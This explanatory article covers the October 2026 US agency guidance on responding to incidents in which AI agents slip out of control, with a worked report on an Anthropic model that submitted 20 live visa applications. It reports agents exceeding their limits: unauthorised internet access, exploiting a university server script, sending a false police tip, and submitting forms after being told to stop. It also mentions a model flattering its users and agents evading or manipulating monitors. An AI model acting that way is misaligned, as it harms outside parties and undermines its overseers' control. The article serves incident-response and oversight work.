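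## The US key practices of October 2026: a failure-response process step by step

A developer that finds an incident still has to work out what happened, keep it from happening again and tell the people affected. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on how to do this, called "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards.

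"Super intelligence" in the title means AI, regardless of how capable the system is. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directed federal agencies to use the term, or its abbreviation SI, in official communications.

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA reports that CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk, non-public systems. The internal prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face was one such system.

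The ten practices fall under five headings: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Few of the methods are new, and many come from NIST's revised general guidance on cybersecurity incidents (NIST, 2025). Together, the practices form a failure-response process, a documented set of steps for detecting a failure, correcting it, checking the correction and telling those who need to know.

### What counts as an incident

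According to National Law Review, the guidance defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures for limiting the task or keeping it under human oversight. It defines an "SI control near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

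Unlike a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target, a control incident is caused by the AI system itself, which may not have broken into anything. The agencies' examples include an AI system moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorisation.

Hoefer points out that a control incident counts under the federal definition whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer, but California's law counts loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission around 26 May, six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and that access would probably have qualified as an incident under the federal definition. The wording "one or more agents" may also let a developer report 1,200 agents on one message board as a single incident.

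Many failures in this field fall outside the definition. The GPT-4o update flattered its users but did not bypass any controls. An agent that falsely claims to have issued a refund makes oversight harder but may not have broken any rule about the scope of its task. A developer can use the same process for such failures but would need to write a wider definition to trigger it.

### Thirteen steps and their records

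The only decision the agencies reserve for senior leadership is whether the risk is acceptable enough to start or resume a run. The other roles in the table are suggestions, chosen so that someone outside the team that ran the test also describes its failure.

| Step | Written record | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | Risk assessment, severity levels, names of those who can stop a run | Safety lead, with a senior leader's signature |
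| 2. Detect | What the agent may do (written beforehand); time and content of the alert | Evaluation team; on-call responder |
| 3. Stop | Which runs stopped, when and on whose order, or why they continued | On-call responder |
| 4. Preserve | List of saved logs, model versions and rejected actions | Security engineer outside the test team |
| 5. Reconstruct | Timeline, with a log entry to support each event | Investigator outside the test team |
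| 6. Check the facts | Each key fact, who or what checked it, and any disagreement | A second person, with a model from another family |
| 7. Find the cause | Cause, evidence, and explanations considered and rejected | Investigator |
| 8. Look for similar cases | Runs searched, search method, cases found | Investigator |
| 9. Correct | Each change, its owner and its date | Engineer responsible for the system |
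| 10. Replay | Whether the new controls catch the recorded incident | Tester who did not build the correction |
| 11. Decide whether to resume | Decision, reasons and residual risk | Senior leader |
| 12. Report internally | After-action report that combines these records and lists what remains unknown | Investigator |
| 13. Notify | Who received which information, and when | A contact named in advance |

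**Preparation and detection.** Severity levels matter most to the person who gets the first alert. They could have moved the decision to continue OpenAI's hacking evaluation in June from the on-call staff to someone more senior. For example, the company could have classed any unauthorised internet access as level 3 of 4 and required a senior leader's signature before a level 3 run continued.

The agencies also recommend drills, outside auditors and a way for outsiders to report problems. One risk assessment can cover several runs. This saves work, but the leader who signs it should state what would make it out of date, such as a stronger model or a new connection to the internet.

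Staff need to write down beforehand what each agent may do, because they may later disagree about whether it broke a rule. In the Philadelphia case, for example, Anthropic had no explicit rule against submitting forms. The tip could still count as an incident because the agencies' definition also covers implicit rules, but a monitor could have checked the agent's actions against an explicit rule.

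The agencies suggest using canaries to detect when an agent has gone beyond its limits. Canaries are decoys, such as a fake password, that no legitimate task requires. The agencies also want operators to test their own monitors by attacking them, since an agent's output may contain text that manipulates the AI system reading it.

**Stopping and preserving.** To contain an incident, the operator shuts down the affected agents, pauses similar ones and cancels any credentials they obtained. Even a responder who decides not to stop a run should record the decision and the reason, because investigators will want to know what the responder knew at the time.

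The agencies want operators to keep the model's weights, its intermediate checkpoints (versions saved during training), the test environment and the logs, as far as an investigation needs them. A model changes during training, so investigators need the right checkpoint to test the version that misbehaved.

The evidence should include actions that a safeguard rejected. If an agent tried 40 times to reach a live website and got through once, a log of completed actions would contain only one odd request, which could pass for an accident. The 39 rejected attempts would show that the agent kept trying and that the safeguard usually worked.

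**Reconstructing and checking.** Tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs let an investigator reconstruct what each agent did and what reasoning it wrote down. The agencies want people to verify the key facts, and they want models from outside the originating model's family to cross-check them. These checks are needed because a model may have taken part in the incident it reviews. METR and Redwood had trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol for this reason when it reviewed an attack.

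A second model from a different family helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two models each miss a fifth of deceptive actions and they miss the same ones, the pair still misses a fifth. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). Models from different companies probably fall somewhere in between, since developers train them on much of the same text. This is a good reason to have a person check the facts the conclusions depend on.

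**Cause and similar cases.** An investigation should establish both the root cause and the weakness that the agent exploited, according to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian summary of the guidance. In one of Anthropic's cases, described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool during a test. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server, used it to run commands there, and finished its calculation. The university can fix that weakness by repairing the script, but the model will still be inclined to look for a way around the next error.

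Anthropic's review shows how a search for similar cases can widen. The company reported that it began reading transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It first examined tests in which the model should have had no internet access, then tests and internal uses in which it had access. In the wider search, it looked for incidents as serious as those it had disclosed over the summer, found none, and then looked for milder ones. The record of such a search has to include what it covered, because "we found no others" could describe a search of a hundred runs or of 481 million.

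**Correcting and replaying.** An agent trained against an imperfect monitor may learn to evade it, so for incidents during training the agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

To test a correction, the operator can replay the recorded incident against the new controls. If the monitor still raises no alert when the agent opens the live website, the correction has failed. The replay tests the controls, not the model. A monitor could pass by recognising one web address, so the tester should also vary details such as the site, the form and the order of steps.

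**Resuming.** Before a restart, the operator confirms that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. The operator also documents the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after corrective action, and a named person accepts it. An entry could read: "We expect a live submission in about 1 run in 5,000, and the monitor stops nine in ten of these. In the 100,000 runs planned, about two submissions will get through. I accept this." A leader who has to sign that estimate is more likely to ask where it came from than one who signs "risk: low". Corrective action in medicine also includes checking that the correction worked, but AI developers have no comparable general duty to check.

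**Telling others.** The agencies list notice last, but they want reporting to continue throughout the process. They recommend notifying every party whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if it was not the final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with that party's responders. They also recommend that a developer first meet its legal duties to the government, then voluntarily send NIST and the NSA an account of the unsanctioned actions and why they happened. Where appropriate, the developer should tell the public as early as feasible.

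A developer may want to finish its investigation before it tells anyone. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police after completing its technical checks. (The article dates the notice to 8 October, but the police gave 7 October.) It was reasonable to confirm first that Claude had sent the tip, but Anthropic did not need to know why before warning the police.

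### A failure report on 20 visa applications

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published an account of several incidents in which its models acted on outside websites. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form but submitted the real form on a live site. The State Department separately confirmed that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website.

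The report below draws on these two accounts, mainly through coverage in PJ Media (*AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers*, 2026), NDTV Profit (*Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*) and Search Engine Journal. "Uncertain" means the accounts conflict, or the entry depends on an inference or a contested judgement. "Undisclosed" means the coverage omits the information, although Anthropic may have it.

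| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department site | Known |
| Months | 19 applications in August, 1 in May | Known |
| Year of the August applications | 2025 or 2026 | Uncertain |
| Model | An unreleased research model | Uncertain |
| Task | Fill in a practice copy of a government form | Uncertain |
| Exact instructions | | Undisclosed |
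| Number of runs of the task | | Undisclosed |
| Effect | The department processed none of the applications, and the model compromised none of its systems | Known |
| Severity | Anthropic: "minimal real-world impact". White House: "unauthorized and fraudulent use" | Uncertain |
| Detection | Late September, according to the White House | Known |
| Why monitoring missed the event | | Undisclosed |
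| Immediate cause | The practice copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident | Uncertain |
| Underlying cause | Persistence: the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping | Uncertain |
| Model versions and rejected actions preserved | | Undisclosed |
| People and models that checked the facts | | Undisclosed |
| Kinds of similar case | Other unwanted forms, commands run on a server, restricted data, ways around limits on web tools | Known |
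| Number of similar cases | | Undisclosed |
| Corrective action | No live internet access in any internal evaluation; changes to training | Known |
| Replay of the incident | | Undisclosed |
| Condition for resuming | Anthropic confirms that its safeguards and monitoring reliably detect such behaviour | Known |
| Person who will decide | | Undisclosed |
| Residual risk | | Undisclosed |
| Notice | State Department on 8 October; White House and public on 9 October | Known |

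The main uncertainty is whether Anthropic and the State Department were describing the same event. Anthropic did not name the agency whose form its model submitted, and the count of 20 came from the department. Hoefer treats the two accounts as describing one event, which is plausible, but PJ Media notes that they came separately.

If the accounts don't match, the report may give the wrong cause. Search Engine Journal describes another evaluation, in which Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission. The model submitted several forms anyway because it expected one more confirmation page. If a similar mistake caused some of the visa applications, making the practice copy load reliably would not prevent a repeat. Cutting off the live internet would prevent real submissions from either cause.

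How long the failure went unnoticed depends on the year of the August applications, and sources disagree about it. PJ Media dates them to 2025, which would mean Anthropic took about 13 months to find them. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to 2026, which would make the delay two months at most. Hoefer gives only the months.

Outsiders also cannot tell how common the behaviour was. According to @IT, Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds to thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour. If 19 runs out of 1,000 each submitted an application in August, the failure rate was 1.9 percent, and a short test should have exposed it. If 19 out of 100,000 did, the behaviour was rare. If a single run submitted all 19 applications, the model may have been stuck in a loop, which would need a different correction.

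Both descriptions of the severity are defensible. The applications did almost no harm, because they were incomplete and the department did not process them. But nothing in the accounts suggests that Anthropic's controls kept them from being complete. A useful severity scale would therefore rate actual and potential harm separately.

Anthropic's condition for restoring internet access is sensible, but the word "reliably" is imprecise. A monitor that catches 90 percent of staged submissions and one that catches 99.9 percent could both meet the condition. Whoever approves the change should set the required detection rate and the number of staged submissions before seeing the result.

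Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, called the disclosures insufficient and urged Anthropic to investigate the causes more deeply. Her comments appear in *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese article based on the Washington Post's reporting, which adds that Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it had found. Her criticism has some merit, since "persistence" describes the models' behaviour without explaining how training produced it.

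Some of the omissions had a good reason. Anthropic withheld the names of outside organisations partly because some of them asked it to, and naming a website could draw attackers to its weaknesses. Neither reason explains leaving out the number of runs.

### Criticisms of the guidance

The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies state that it is not legal advice, so developers can ignore it without penalty. PJ Media points out that the White House's demand for immediate disclosure named no penalty either. The guidance could still gain some force indirectly. National Law Review expects courts to use it as a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and its definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. That would give companies a reason to keep the records, though mostly after something had gone wrong.

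A TechRadar article objects that the guidance is written for AI laboratories and not for those their agents harm. About half of the incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The author's security company has a commercial interest in this objection, but the guidance does have this gap. For example, developers should cancel the credentials they control, but an outside organisation has to find and cancel any access the agent gained to its systems.

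The agencies recommend notifying victims and sharing transcripts with them, so the criticism goes too far if it implies that the agencies forgot them. But victims also need their own logs to see what happened to their systems, because a transcript shows only what the agent tried to do. TechRadar advises organisations to keep those logs out of agents' reach. It also calls for companies that use agents to publish their own near misses, which the developer may never see.

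The agencies' definition of "uninstructed" excludes actions directed by an attacker. If an agent obeys hidden instructions on a web page to send files to a stranger, the agencies treat the action as instructed. They separate these actions from uninstructed ones because a combined count would hide which problem was growing. An agent that was tricked needs better protection against false instructions, while one that crossed a boundary on its own may need different training.

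The distinction makes no difference to someone who has lost their files. It is also hard to apply at the start of an investigation, when nobody knows the cause. A developer that wanted fewer control incidents on its record could blame an ambiguous case on text the agent had read. The safest approach is to start the process whenever an agent does something it was not supposed to do, classify the cause later, and publish the number of cases under each cause, including "unknown".

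National Law Review also notes that the guidance does not mention legal privilege, which lets a company withhold certain communications with its lawyers from opponents in court. It advises companies to put investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This advice is in tension with the agencies' recommendations. A company usually loses the privilege if it shares a privileged document with a victim or the public, so lawyers who want to preserve the privilege have a reason to keep the report private.

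Separating the facts from the legal advice would remove much of the conflict. Privilege generally covers what a company tells its lawyers, but not the underlying facts. The company could put the timeline, logs, cause and corrective action in a report written for sharing, and put advice on who might sue in a separate document. Only a change in the law, such as a safe harbour, would remove engineers' fear that the shared report could help a plaintiff.

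### Gaps that NIST's workshop identified

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and other organisations. The workshop followed from the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident response plans (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). NIST later published the findings, several of which concern steps that are harder to carry out than the guidance suggests.

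Investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions. If a model submits a live form in 1 run out of 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 reruns without a submission to rule out that rate at 95 percent confidence. A few clean reruns are therefore almost no evidence that the developer has fixed the problem, and a failure that does not recur may still have been real.

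A developer can often test a cause without reproducing the original event. In the visa case, a team could build an offline copy of the government website and run the task 200 times with a practice form that fails to load and 200 times with one that works. If the model went to the imitation live form in 30 of the first 200 runs and in none of the second 200, the broken form would almost certainly be part of the cause. If the rates were similar, the team would need to look for another explanation. The comparison requires the original model version, which is another reason to preserve it.

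Prompts, outputs and records of tool use can contain medical details, passwords or trade secrets. Participants saw a conflict between preserving this evidence for investigators and protecting the people it concerns, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A developer could keep full records for a short period, and keep them longer only for runs connected to an incident. But the short period has to be longer than the time it usually takes to discover a failure, and in 2026 discovery sometimes took months.

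The evidence may also be split among several companies. If a hospital buys an agent from a reseller, the developer may hold the model's records and a cloud provider may hold the server logs, while the hospital sees only the result. Participants recommended contracts that guarantee notice of incidents, audit rights and access to evidence. Without such terms, a hospital that suspects a failure may have no right to see what the agent did.

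Ordinary security monitoring can also miss the start of a failure, because it records network traffic and logins but not changes in the model's behavior or hidden instructions in documents the model has read. Participants wanted better records of the model's reasoning and decisions. They also warned that agents may act faster than people can respond, which supports the agencies' advice to shut down affected runs automatically.

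The workshop also called for common formats and consistent terms for incident reports, without which nobody can combine different developers' figures.

NIST plans to update its general incident guidance. According to MeriTalk, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part B could extend the process to failures that break no security control, such as a medical model that misses a misplaced tube. NIST has set no deadline for either part.
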